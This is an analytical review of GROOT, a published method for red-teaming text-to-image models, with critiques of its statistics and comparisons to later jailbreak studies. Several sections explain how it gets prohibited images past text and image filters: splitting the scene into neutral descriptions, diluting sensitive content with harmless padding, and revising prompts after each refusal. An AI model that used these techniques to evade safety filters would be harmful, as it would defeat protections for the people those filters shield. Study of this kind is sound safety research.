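# GROOT: tree-based adversarial testing of text-to-image models

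## What GROOT is and how it works

GROOT is an automated method for testing the safety of text-to-image models, AI systems that produce pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. It starts from an openly prohibited request, called the seed prompt. A language model rewords that request repeatedly until the image generator produces the prohibited picture or time runs out. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Groot*, a preprint posted in February of that year. The eight researchers, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and ShanghaiTech University in China, tested it on DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. By their own labelling, it succeeded 93.66% of the time.

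The GROOT paper gives two reasons for wanting such a tool. Developers need to test how well their safety measures work, and regulators have begun to write rules for generative AI without what the paper considers a robust way to check a model's safety. Earlier automated methods needed many queries and often changed the meaning of the request, while writing test prompts by hand did not scale. The change of meaning is probably the more serious fault, because a tester learns very little from a prompt that passes every check but produces a harmless picture. GROOT therefore has to reword a request while keeping the scene, and its tree is meant to help with that.

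### The two filters

A commercial image generator usually has two filters. The text filter accepts or blocks the prompt before the model makes a picture, and the image filter accepts or blocks the finished picture before the user sees it. Liu and colleagues depict DALL-E 3 this way.

The real system had more safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists refusals by ChatGPT, prompt classifiers, blocklists of forbidden terms, automatic rewriting of the prompt, and image classifiers. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, where customers could also run DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote every prompt before the content filter evaluated it. Customers could not turn this off, and the same prompt could be rewritten differently each time, according to Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt transformation*. OpenAI's API also rewrote prompts, if a developer quoted its documentation correctly in the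 forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*.

ChatGPT Images 2.0, like DALL-E 3, has checks on both the prompt and the image. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model says these checks now use a reasoning model that reads both text and images. OpenAI tested the model with prompts written to provoke violations, and in standard mode an automated grader marked 685 of the 3,112 resulting images as prohibited. The prompt check caught 529 of these, and the image check caught 129 of the remaining 156. An attack that gets past only one check will therefore usually fail, and GROOT has a separate step for each.

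GROOT is also a black-box test, meaning that the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a black-box attacker as someone with little or no knowledge of the system, who may still be able to query it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model architecture, and a gray-box attacker knows something in between. In GROOT, the testers could send a prompt and get back a picture or an error message, and the wording of the message showed which filter had refused. They could not see the rule or score behind the refusal. This makes the test realistic, since an ordinary user is in the same position, but it also means the tester can't tell why a prompt passed.

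### The Prompt Parse Tree

Before changing the seed prompt, GROOT turns it into a tree called a Prompt Parse Tree. The idea comes from parse trees in linguistics and computer science, as does the standard notation for a context-free grammar, G = (V, Σ, R, S). In an ordinary grammar of English, Σ is the set of words, called terminal symbols because nothing expands them further. V is the set of categories that do expand, such as "noun phrase". R is the set of production rules, such as the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and S is the symbol from which every derivation starts. The leaves of the finished tree, read from left to right, form the original sentence, which is called the tree's yield.

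GROOT's tree has three kinds of node. An object node stands for a thing in the picture, and an attribute node describes an object. A relation node connects objects with one another or with further relations, and the root is always a relation. In the borrowed notation, relations and objects belong to V and attributes to Σ, but an object with no attributes also counts as terminal.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Two men are fighting against each other in a church." The church contains the fight, so "Contain" is the root. Below it are the church, an object, and "Fighting", a relation that branches into the two men. A longer version of the example makes one man strong and the church glorious, and these adjectives become attribute nodes:

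```
Contain (relation)
├── Church (object)
│   └── glorious (attribute)
└── Fighting (relation)
    ├── Man 1 (object)
    │   └── strong (attribute)
    └── Man 2 (object)
```

The tree is a sensible picture of the scene, but it doesn't work as a grammar. GROOT partly concedes this, saying that it does not explicitly define the production rules R or the yield and that a language model builds and interprets the tree instead. Without R there is no grammar in the technical sense, because nothing determines which trees are legal. The leaves of the tree above, from left to right, are "glorious", "strong" and "Man 2". Nobody could recover the sentence from these leaves, which omit the fighting because it is in the interior of the tree. The textbook definition also keeps V and Σ separate, but here the same man is in Σ only if he has no adjective.

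So the grammar is an analogy, and GROOT's structure is closer to what computer-vision researchers call a scene graph, a list of the things in a picture with their properties and relations. Defenders can use scene graphs too. In *USD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) build them from generated pictures and look for harmful attributes and relations.

Because these rules are missing, two runs of the language model could parse the same prompt into different trees, and no formal test would show which was right. Liu and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero to get more consistent results, but this doesn't ensure that the parsing is correct. The tree is still useful because it lets the program rework one element of a scene without changing the rest.

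### Two steps and a loop

The first step, semantic decomposition, targets the text filter. GROOT assembles a prompt from the short phrases in the tree and submits it. If the text filter blocks the prompt, GROOT selects a leaf and uses a language model such as GPT-4 to describe that element in more detail, as a small scene with its own objects, attributes and relations. This description becomes a new subtree, and GROOT tries again. The process is meant to produce a set of fairly neutral descriptions that the filter will accept, where it would have blocked a plain statement of the scene, and from which the image model will still draw the scene.

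The paper is not quite consistent about how GROOT selects the leaf. In one passage it chooses at random, while in another the language model checks each leaf against the content policy and identifies the ones that need work. The difference affects how much the tree contributes, since a random choice makes little use of it. The paper's own example of this step hardly needs a tree, because it only replaces one sensitive noun with a blander description of the same thing. OpenAI had already reported this weakness in input classifiers in October 2023, four months before the preprint. Its system card calls such wordings "visual synonyms" and cites them as evidence that the classifiers need other safeguards behind them.

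The second step, sensitive element drowning (called "irrelevant element drowning" in the paper's results table), targets the image filter. GROOT surrounds the sensitive content with harmless content so that the sensitive part makes up less of the picture. The sensitive part is meant to stay intact, because the picture would no longer match the original request if the harmless content crowded it out.

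GROOT runs both steps in a loop. It submits a prompt, uses the error message to work out which filter blocked it, revises the prompt, and submits it again, for up to ten minutes per seed prompt. The paper gives pseudocode for splitting a node into a subtree, but not for the drowning step or for choosing between the two.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Liu and colleagues offer a reason why each step should work. For the text filter, the reason concerns attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weighs the parts of its input against one another. They write that attention mechanisms "falter with closely packed sensitive elements", so spreading those elements across the prompt helps it pass. They presumably mean that a filter reacts to a concentration of sensitive words but misses the same content when it is spread across a prompt. Taken literally, the quoted phrase implies the opposite,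 that an attacker should pack sensitive words more closely.

That is plausible, but the paper cites nothing for it and does not measure attention in any filter, which is impossible with a black-box system. It is also unclear whether attention is always involved. Part of DALL-E 3's defence was a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms with no attention mechanism. A prompt gets past it by avoiding those terms, however far apart the remaining words are.

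The authors measured how often prompts succeeded in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see how much that part contributes. A prompt succeeded if the model produced a prohibited picture, and the authors labelled all the results by hand. Decomposition alone succeeded 88.15% of the time, drowning alone 74.66%, and the two together 93.66%.

These numbers are evidence that the reworded prompts often passed, but much weaker evidence for the explanation of why they passed, and in one respect they fit that explanation poorly. Drowning is meant to get past the image filter, but an attempt succeeds only if it also passes the text filter, so with drowning alone, about three quarters of attempts passed a text filter that the step was not aimed at. Perhaps the text filters would have let most of the seed prompts through anyway, or perhaps harmless padding weakens text filters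 too. A run with the unaltered seed prompts would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the results table doesn't include one. Decomposition alone also got most of its pictures past the image filter, and adding drowning raised the success rate by about five and a half percentage points.

The other support comes from an appendix, where the pass rate rises with the size of the tree and comes close to 100% at ten nodes (the church scene above has seven). The appendix describes the horizontal axis as the number of nodes in one place, the number of leaves in another and the maximum height in a third, and these can differ a lot for the same tree. Even if the axis shows the number of nodes, a bigger tree also produces a longer, more detailed prompt and gives the language model more chances to soften it, any of which could raise the pass rate. The authors kept their other settings fixed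 and attribute the rise to the node count, but keeping those settings fixed doesn't rule out these other explanations.

For the image filter, the claim is that irrelevant content can "overload" it. Here there is better evidence from elsewhere, although it suggests a different mechanism. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, could read the code of the image filter in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-source model. That filter uses CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers, to reduce the whole picture to a single vector x. It then compares x with 17 fixed vectors, each of which represents a sensitive concept c, by their cosine similarity:

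sim(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

The filter blocks a picture if its similarity to any sensitive concept exceeds that concept's threshold. Because the single vector x has to summarise the whole picture, unrelated detail moves it away from the sensitive concepts, and the similarity can drop below the threshold even though the offending part is still plainly visible. Rando and colleagues call this dilution. The term fits better than "overload" because the filter does the same small amount of arithmetic for a crowded picture as for an empty one.

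They also worked out what the 17 concepts were. All of them concerned sexual content, so the filter had no rule against violence. A violent picture would pass without any drowning, and a tester who had added harmless content could easily credit the drowning by mistake. GROOT tested a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, so these details may not carry over exactly.

DALL-E 3's image filter had a related weakness, at least for sexual content. According to OpenAI's system card, the original classifier caught only one picture (1.6%) in a hard set of 64 prohibited pictures, many with only a small offensive area. OpenAI tuned the classifier, cleaned its training labels and trained it on composite pictures in which only a fifth of the area was offensive. It also had the classifier score three overlapping crops of each picture and keep the highest score. Detection on the hard set rose to 78.1%. This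 makes the premise behind drowning more believable, since small offensive regions were hard to catch. But better training and closer inspection of each region removed much of the difficulty, which one would not expect if the filter had simply had too much to process.

Microsoft describes a sequence in which the language model revises the prompt before the filter evaluates it. If OpenAI's own service worked in the same order, DALL-E 3's text filter received only a paraphrase of GROOT's prompt. A prompt might then have passed partly because of the paraphrase, or by luck, since a second submission could produce a different one. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this, though the interface returned the revised prompt with the picture and they could have compared it with the original.

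A direct test of the explanation would not have been hard to design. For the text filter, one could keep a prompt's words the same and vary only the distance between the sensitive ones. For the image filter, one could add harmless surroundings to one picture in measured amounts and record the score each time, which is possible with an open filter like Stable Diffusion's. The paper reports neither experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run even the first on DALL-E 3, because the model was removed from the API on 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page.

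## The authors' experiment and the 93.66% figure

DALL-E 3 is no longer available through the API, so the 93.66% figure can only be judged from what Liu and colleagues published about the experiment. They had ChatGPT write 30 seed prompts for each of ten kinds of content that OpenAI's policy prohibits, and checked by hand that every prompt belonged to its category. The tests covered DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, and each method had ten minutes per prompt. The authors ran everything five times because image generators and language models can both give different results for the same input. They counted an attempt as successful if they judged the picture to be prohibited.

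The paper compares four methods: GROOT, each of its two steps alone, and an earlier program called SneakyPrompt. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Category | GROOT | Decomposition alone | Drowning alone | SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 87.88 | 81.82 | 36.36 | 31.42 |
| Harassment | 96.97 | 96.97 | 100.00 | 20.00 |
| Violence | 96.97 | 81.82 | 84.85 | 42.86 |
| Self-harm | 93.94 | 84.85 | 39.39 | 45.71 |
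| Sexual | 66.67 | 57.58 | 18.18 | 57.14 |
| Shocking | 90.91 | 81.82 | 51.52 | 51.43 |
| Illegal activity | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 20.00 |
| Deception | 96.97 | 93.94 | 96.97 | 5.71 |
| Political | 100.00 | 93.94 | 100.00 | 2.86 |
| Public and personal health | 100.00 | 100.00 | 96.97 | 2.86 |
| Spam | 100.00 | 100.00 | 96.97 | 0.00 |
| Total, as published | 93.66 | 88.15 | 74.66 | 25.45 |
| Total, recounted | 340 of 363 | 321 of 363 | 271 of 363 | 98 of 385 |

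### A recount

The last row is calculated from the published percentages and does not appear in the paper. Every percentage for GROOT and its two steps corresponds to a whole number out of 33. For example, 96.97% is 32 out of 33. SneakyPrompt's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 35, although one is off by 0.01 percentage points. Neither 33 nor 35 matches the 30 prompts per category given in the text, and the table has eleven categories while the text has ten. The rows of the decomposition column add up to 321 successes, or 88.43%, but the published total of 88.15% corresponds to 320.

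These slips are minor and don't obviously favour GROOT, but they leave it unclear what the table counts, which is a more serious problem. Running thirty prompts five times on each of three models should give 450 runs per category, and the percentages don't fit 450 either. The paper doesn't explain how the runs became 33 results. If a prompt counted as a success whenever one of its five rounds succeeded, a method that worked only 40% of the time would score about 92%, assuming the rounds were independent. If the authors used an average or a majority instead, 93.66% would be a much stronger result.

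The different denominators also suggest that GROOT and SneakyPrompt were not tested on exactly the same prompts. Outsiders can't easily check, because Liu and colleagues withheld their full dataset for safety reasons.

### SneakyPrompt and the methods left out

The table compares GROOT only with SneakyPrompt, so the significance of GROOT's lead depends on how good SneakyPrompt is. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) built SneakyPrompt to measure how well safety filters withstand deliberately altered prompts. The program takes a prompt that a filter blocks and replaces the sensitive words, choosing the replacements by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward is larger when the resulting picture is closer in meaning to the original prompt, and a blocked prompt earns a penalty that grows with the number of queries. SneakyPrompt and GROOT are both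 designed to pass the filter while keeping the scene, but SneakyPrompt changes single words, whereas GROOT redescribes the scene.

SneakyPrompt did much better than 25.45% in Yang and colleagues' own tests. Its bypass rate, the share of altered prompts that got past the filter, was 57.15% on DALL-E 2, the predecessor of DALL-E 3, with an average of about 24 queries. The bypass rate averaged 96.37% across six filters on Stable Diffusion. Yang and colleagues measured separately how closely the pictures resembled the intended ones, so their bypass rate would not be directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' hand-labelled successes, even on the same model.

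Liu and colleagues allowed SneakyPrompt 60 queries, the default limit in Yang and colleagues' first version, so the query limit was fair. The ten-minute limit may have been tighter, as it left ten seconds per query. SneakyPrompt's older design was probably a bigger handicap. It often replaces words with meaningless strings, and by late 2023 DALL-E 3 and Midjourney had language models checking prompts, which can reject nonsense as well as prohibited content. The final version of SneakyPrompt has a setting that limits it to common English words, which lowered the bypass rate by less than four points on average in Yang and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

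Liu and colleagues left out three older programs, TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, which come from research on fooling text classifiers. TextFooler substitutes synonyms, TextBugger swaps, removes or replaces important words, and BAE masks part of the text and has a language model fill the gap. They say they excluded these programs because the programs focus on text filters, fail against image filters, and produce pictures too far from the original request.

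Yang and colleagues had already tested all three programs, and their results only partly support this. The programs scored 0%, 1% and 0% on DALL-E 2. But they got between 94% and 100% of prompts past Stable Diffusion's own filter once, and that filter examines the finished picture. Their pictures strayed further from the intended ones than SneakyPrompt's did, and only 27% to 39% of attempts passed again when Yang and colleagues reused the successful prompts.

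It was reasonable to exclude such weak methods from a test on DALL-E 3. But the GROOT paper's list of contributions should not name TextFooler and TextBugger among the methods that GROOT outperforms, because the experiment did not include them.

### Was GROOT the first?

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues say that GROOT is, to the best of their knowledge, "the first automated framework" for testing whether text-to-image models resist producing prohibited content. This is wrong, because the first version of SneakyPrompt appeared nine months earlier, in May 2023, and Yang and colleagues described it as the "first automated attack framework". Liu and colleagues knew of SneakyPrompt, since they use it as their baseline.

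The abstract makes a narrower claim, that GROOT is the first automated framework to use "tree-based semantic transformation". This is easier to defend, but the underlying idea was not new either. Two months before GROOT appeared, *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) described the Divide-and-Conquer Attack, which is also automated and also uses language models to split a prohibited scene into parts and describe each part neutrally. Deng and Chen also tested it on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. The GROOT paper does not cite this work, but the two papers appeared so close together that the groups may well have had the idea independently.

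The Divide-and-Conquer Attack uses a fixed scheme of scene components, while a GROOT tree can keep branching. The Divide-and-Conquer Attack also has no separate step for the image filter and writes its prompts without querying the image generator, while GROOT revises a prompt after each refusal. GROOT's combination of an expandable tree, a feedback loop and drowning is still new, but it is a smaller advance than either claim to be "first" suggests.

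In the November 2024 revision of their paper, Deng and Chen report bypass rates with GPT-4 of 74.8% on DALL-E 3 and 64% on Midjourney. These are the shares of altered prompts that passed the filter on a single submission. GROOT could keep trying for ten minutes, and even two independent tries at 74.8% would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Tries on the same seed prompt aren't really independent, and the two studies count different things, so the methods may not be equally good, but GROOT's higher figure could come from repeated tries rather than from its tree.

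### Where the lead comes from

GROOT's lead over SneakyPrompt is 68 percentage points. On deception, politics, health and spam, GROOT succeeded 131 times out of 132 and SneakyPrompt 4 times out of 140. By the recount, these four of the eleven categories account for about 35 of the 68 points. In the other seven, GROOT still leads by 90% to 38%.

GROOT's lead is much smaller on sexual content, where it scored 22 out of 33 and SneakyPrompt scored 20 out of 35. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and decomposition alone did no better than SneakyPrompt, at 19 out of 33. SneakyPrompt also seems best suited to this category. In the first version, it uses a list of not-safe-for-work terms and a classifier for such text to find the words to replace. A prompt about spam or an election may contain no such word, so SneakyPrompt might replace a harmless word or one that the picture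 needed. That would explain most of its near-zero scores. If so, more than half of GROOT's lead comes from subjects that SneakyPrompt was never designed to handle.

Deng and Chen also had the least success with sexual content, at 44% on DALL-E 3 and 40% on Midjourney. They attribute this to stricter rules for such content. GROOT scores lowest in the same category, so its score there is probably the best single guide to how it performs against a strict filter.

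### Were the seed prompts blocked to begin with?

Drowning alone often succeeded, even though it isn't aimed at the text filter. In the table, it succeeded 129 times out of 132 on deception, politics, health and spam, and all 66 times on harassment and illegal activity. On the remaining five categories it succeeded 76 times out of 165, or 46%, the same rate as SneakyPrompt.

The simplest explanation is that the filters hardly blocked those six categories, in which case many of the seed prompts might have passed unaltered. Liu and colleagues checked that the prompts violated OpenAI's policy, but they do not report checking whether the filters blocked them.

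Both of the closest earlier studies did check whether the models blocked their unaltered prompts. Yang and colleagues reported that DALL-E 2 blocked all of theirs, but Stable Diffusion's own filter blocked only 63%, so more than a third of the prompts needed no attack on that model. Deng and Chen confirmed beforehand that the models rejected all 100 of their seed prompts.

Without this baseline, 93.66% could mean very different things, and the published table doesn't show which is correct. If the filters refused every seed prompt, GROOT got about 94% of the refused prompts through. If they refused only one in ten, and GROOT caused none of the others to fail, GROOT got only about 37% of the refused prompts through.

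The problem is worse because Liu and colleagues applied categories from OpenAI's policy to all three models. Yang and colleagues describe Midjourney as blocking pictures unsuitable for a PG-13 audience, and the Stable Diffusion filter that Rando and colleagues examined covered only sexual content. Stable Diffusion XL's filter may have been somewhat broader, but it may still not have covered spam, so a picture about spam from that model is not good evidence that GROOT defeated a filter.

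Yang and colleagues had also tested padding earlier, by trying Rando and colleagues' padded prompts on DALL-E 2, and none passed. The prompts and the model were different from GROOT's, but the gap between 75% and zero for such similar techniques makes me wonder how hard GROOT's seed prompts were.

Liu and colleagues' efficiency graph also supports this. It shows pass rates after one to five queries, and GROOT's is near 100% from the first. The first submission can come before the program has split any leaf, so if such prompts nearly always passed, the loop of refusals and revisions added little. The pass rate also exceeds the overall success rate, so it presumably counts prompts that got past the filters whether or not the picture was prohibited. Stopping at five queries also puts SneakyPrompt at a disadvantage, since it needed about 24 on average in its own DALL-E 2 test.

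However, the filters must have blocked at least some of the prompts, because the pass rate rose with the size of the tree. The low scores for hate, self-harm and sexual content with drowning alone suggest the same. Most likely, filtering was strict in perhaps five categories and there was very little in the other six. On those five, GROOT scored 144 out of 165, or 87%, compared with 78% for decomposition alone. That is a good result, and 87% is a fairer summary of what the method did than 93.66%.

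### What counted as a prohibited picture

The success rate also depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues do not state how many people labelled the pictures, whether the labellers knew which method had produced each one, or how often two labellers agreed. Studies that rely on human judgement usually report agreement, often corrected for chance. Agreement matters here because the boundary is vague and because the people who designed the method also judged whether it worked.

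The paper's example pictures from DALL-E 3 show how vague the boundary is. Some are clear violations, such as one of a teenager about to self-injure, but others are mild. The harassment example shows a man pointing aggressively at a woman, and the shocking content example shows a protester making a rude gesture at the police. The sexual content example shows a nude couple in a bath with rose petals, which Liu and colleagues say only "could be interpreted as suggestive". A stricter labeller might have rejected several of these as violations, and an ordinary film could contain all of them.

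None of the six examples comes from deception, politics, health or spam, the categories where GROOT's lead is largest. It is hard to imagine what a prohibited picture of spam would look like, since spam means sending something to many people who didn't ask for it, and a picture of someone sending junk mail isn't spam. If the labellers counted any picture that matched the seed prompt, a perfect score for spam would mean only that the generator had followed its instructions.

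The paper gives no separate results for the three models either. If each model contributed a third of the results, GROOT must have scored at least about 81% on each, since the average could not otherwise reach 93.66% even with perfect scores on the other two. GROOT would then have done well on all three, subject to the doubts about labels and seed prompts. SneakyPrompt's 25.45% average is consistent with a much wider range of results, from about 25% on every model to 76% on Stable Diffusion and nothing on the other two. If success on any one model was enough, neither calculation holds, and GROOT's score might come largely from the easiest model.

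### A new name and a lower number

*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) still cited the work under its original title in September 2026, but GROOT's developers now call the method TREANT. They report an overall success rate of 88.5%, which they present as confirming the value of semantic decomposition. This is close to the old result for decomposition alone, which was 88.15% as published and 88.43% by the recount. The new figure may come from the same experiment with drowning left out, and so reflect decomposition alone, though neither old figure rounds to 88.5%.

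## Tests by other researchers

Nobody outside GROOT's own team appears to have published results from running the program, but a largely different group has tested GROOT's prompts on another image generator. In *ART* (NeurIPS 2024), Li, Chen and colleagues found that 30.30% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture. In the developers' own experiment, GROOT succeeded 209 times out of 231 (90.5%) on the same seven categories.

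The two experiments used different generators, filters and definitions of success, so the drop is weaker evidence against GROOT than it would be in a direct replication.

### The ART experiment

ART stands for automatic red-teaming, which means attacking a system automatically to find its weaknesses. Li and colleagues focused on accidents, where an ordinary user types something harmless and gets an unsafe picture, whereas most red-teaming of image generators assumes a malicious user. In ART, one language model writes prompts, and a second model that can interpret pictures reviews each result and suggests changes. The process starts with a harmless prompt about a cat, a harmful category and a list of keywords for that category.

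Four judge models first checked whether each prompt looked harmless, and any one of them could reject it. If the prompt passed, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made five pictures from it without the model's usual safety filters. Six image detectors then examined the pictures, and the prompt succeeded if at least one picture was unsafe.

Li and colleagues ran 255 of ART's prompts in each category but had only 33 of GROOT's. The number 33 matches the fractions in GROOT's results table. These are the results, with GROOT's counts out of 33:

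| Category | GROOT successes, original test | GROOT prompts that passed the judges | GROOT successes, ART's test | GROOT rate, ART's test (%) | ART rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 29 | 2 | 1 | 3.03 | 52.55 |
| Harassment | 32 | 24 | 11 | 33.33 | 52.94 |
| Violence | 32 | 20 | 19 | 57.58 | 72.55 |
| Self-harm | 31 | 5 | 2 | 6.06 | 54.12 |
| Sexual | 22 | 2 | 2 | 6.06 | 48.63 |
| Shocking | 30 | 21 | 15 | 45.45 | 59.22 |
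| Illegal activity | 33 | 27 | 20 | 60.61 | 53.73 |
| Total | 209 | 101 | 70 | 30.30 | 56.25 |

GROOT's success rate ranged from 3.03% for hate to 60.61% for illegal activity, the only category where it beat ART. Of the 161 prompts that failed, the judges had rejected 130, and Li and colleagues never tried those on Stable Diffusion. The other 31 produced no unsafe images.

Most of the rejections came from one judge, Llama Guard 2, a language model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 101 of the 231 prompts, including 30 of the 33 for hate and 27 of the 33 for self-harm. The other three judges together would have rejected at most ten of the hate prompts and six of the self-harm prompts. GROOT's very low scores in these two categories therefore mostly reflect how Llama Guard 2 classified the wording.

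### A transfer test, not a replication

Security researchers call this kind of experiment a transfer test because it applies an attack developed against one system to another. GROOT had developed its prompts against DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, so they had to pass those systems' own filters but not Llama Guard.

GROOT also normally revises a prompt after each refusal. Li and colleagues used its prompts without revision, while ART could adjust its prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5 over fifty rounds. The drowning step had no purpose in this test either, since there was no image filter to get past, and the harmless surroundings it adds may only have made the sensitive content less prominent.

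ART had another advantage, because Li and colleagues had trained its writer on prompts that three of the four prompt judges accepted. But the fourth judge, Llama Guard, flagged only 43 of ART's 1,785 prompts, so ART does seem to be much better at writing prompts that look harmless.

It is also unclear which GROOT prompts Li and colleagues used. They describe them as the prompts reported in the GROOT paper, but it prints only a few examples, so the full set presumably came from the project's website or its developers. The description suggests finished prompts rather than seed prompts. If so, it is surprising that 31 of the 33 sexual prompts failed a check for harmless wording, since GROOT had supposedly got 22 of the 33 past commercial filters. Any seed prompts in the set would have lowered GROOT's score unfairly.

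Li and colleagues also ran ART on Stable Diffusion XL, one of GROOT's original targets, and ART's success rate rose to 63.31%. They report no GROOT result for that model, which would have allowed a closer comparison. A real replication would run the whole GROOT program, including its loop, against the original systems.

### Which prompts to count

Li and colleagues' headline rates divide the successes by all the prompts, including those that the judges rejected. Dividing by only the prompts that passed gives a different winner:

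| Method | Successes among all prompts | Successes among prompts that passed the judges |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 70 of 231 (30.3%) | 70 of 101 (69.3%) |
| ART | 1,004 of 1,785 (56.2%) | 1,004 of 1,563 (64.2%) |

The reversal isn't strong evidence that GROOT's prompts were better once they had passed. With only 101 prompts, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance. The mix of categories also differs from ART's, with only nine of the 101 prompts coming from hate, self-harm and sexual content. Giving ART the same mix, though, would raise its rate only to about 65%.

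All prompts is the right denominator for Li and colleagues' purpose, because a prompt that looks harmful is no evidence about innocent users, and a method that produces many such prompts wastes time. Neither denominator is quite right for deliberate misuse, which depends on whether the generator's own filter would accept the prompt. Some of the 130 rejected prompts might have worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had no filter in this test. If all of them had, GROOT would have scored 200 out of 231, or 87%. Its success rate on the unfiltered model therefore lies between 30% and 87%, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion.

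Li and colleagues also object that GROOT needs an unsafe seed prompt, which they think makes it hard to generalise or extend. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to find unsafe images that users get by accident. But a test of deliberate misuse has to start from a prohibited request, because a malicious user does. Seed prompts are easy to produce, since GROOT's developers had ChatGPT write theirs. ART itself has to be given a harmful category and keywords, so it also starts from a description of the harm.

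The experiment is not fully independent, because Tianwei Zhang of Nanyang Technological University is an author of both papers. This may have helped Li and colleagues obtain the prompts. They were also presenting ART as the better method, so they had a reason to choose a test that suited it. The success criterion they chose favours ART's particular strength, although none of this makes their counts wrong.

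### How reliable were ART's detectors?

The image detectors sometimes flagged ordinary pictures. Li and colleagues put 255 captions of everyday photographs through the same procedure, and 16 (6.27%) counted as successes. The detectors raised 24 flags across those 16 captions, so at least half of the 16 counted as successes because of a single flag.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) later tested three of ART's image detectors on 433 non-sexual DALL-E 3 pictures that people had already labelled. Only 20% to 26% of the pictures that a detector flagged had been labelled as explicit violations. About 20% of all the pictures were violations, so a detector that flagged everything would have been right almost as often.

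These pictures came from attacks on a well-defended system and probably included many borderline ones, so the detectors may have been more accurate on Li and colleagues' pictures. Even so, GROOT's 30.30% and ART's 56.25% probably include a fair number of pictures that a person would have judged acceptable. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried ART's models on a local image generator with a strict filter for sexual content, and people confirmed no successes.

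### Newer tests on commercial systems

Tests from 2026 give much lower success rates for DALL-E 3 than GROOT's 93.66%. In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack and five older ones, but not GROOT, using 200 human-written not-safe-for-work prompts. They measured the share of altered prompts that passed the text filter and, among those, the share that gave at least one successful picture in eight. A picture was successful if it passed the image filter and a separate detector classed it as unsafe. The overall success rate is supposed to be the product of the two shares.

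JANUS had the highest overall rate on DALL-E 3, at 3.39%. Only 12.98% of its prompts passed the text filter, and 12.62% of those led to a successful picture. These two figures multiply to 1.64%, not 3.39%, and another table in the paper gives 1.39% for the same full method. With one picture per prompt instead of eight, the rate was zero. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, an open model, JANUS reached 43.15%. The closest GROOT figure is probably its 66.67% score for sexual content across its three generators, which is far above any of the DALL-E 3 figures.

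Kharlapenko and colleagues, of the company White Circle, were also promoting their own method, RISE, but they used a stricter standard than most. They tried each prompt three times and, for their main results, counted it as a success only if a person confirmed an explicit violation. For nudity, RISE's best success rates were 13.33% on DALL-E 3, 9.47% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.27% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Its rates on DALL-E 3 were only 0.9% for self-injury and an estimated 5.4% for graphic violence. They also rebuilt JANUS, whose code they could not obtain, and their version failed on DALL-E 3.

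Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their results and earlier ones to unreliable judge models. In one test, they rebuilt an attack called FGPI, whose developers had reported a success rate of 85.71% on DALL-E 3, and ran it on a local system. A judge like the one in the original work counted 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) as successes. With nothing else changed, a judge calibrated against human labels counted only 5 (6.7%).

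GROOT's developers labelled their pictures by hand, so they avoided this error, but human labellers also disagree with each other. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence, even though labellers could mark doubtful cases as borderline. GROOT scored at least 87% in the similar categories of hate, violence and self-harm, but different labellers could have produced quite different scores.

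Some newer results are higher. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of prompt that an ordinary user could write without special software. They made 150 attempts with each kind on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, and report success rates from 49.33% to 74.00%. If these rates are right, a tester can often bypass the filters without a tree or an automated loop.

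These rates call for caution. Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing safety checkers and their own inspection of the pictures, and they give no success rate for unaltered requests on the four commercial systems. Four of their twenty rates do not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 150. For example, 62.33% would be 93.5. The 74.47% in their abstract comes from a different experiment, in which one safety checker examined pictures from an old version of Stable Diffusion. They cite GROOT under its later name, TREANT, but did not run it.

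Both studies tested Google's image generator. Mustafa and colleagues reported rates of 50% to 71%, while Kharlapenko and colleagues reported 9.47% for nudity. The two groups may have tested different versions. The type of content also makes a large difference, as RISE had an estimated rate of 47% for self-injury on the same Google model where its rate for nudity was below 10%.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Dangers of Compositional Generation*, argue that harmless concepts can combine into a harmful picture even when nothing in the prompt is explicitly harmful, which is close to GROOT's premise of semantic decomposition. They report that their attack, CoRA, significantly improves success rates while preserving the meaning of the request, although their abstract gives no figures. Their work makes it more plausible that decomposition exploits a real weakness, but they did not test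 GROOT or measure how often it succeeds.

### SneakyPrompt as a common measure

Since none of these newer studies ran GROOT, the best link between them is SneakyPrompt, the older program that GROOT's developers used for comparison. Its success rate has varied from nothing to 100%:

| Study | Generator | What counted as a success | SneakyPrompt's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
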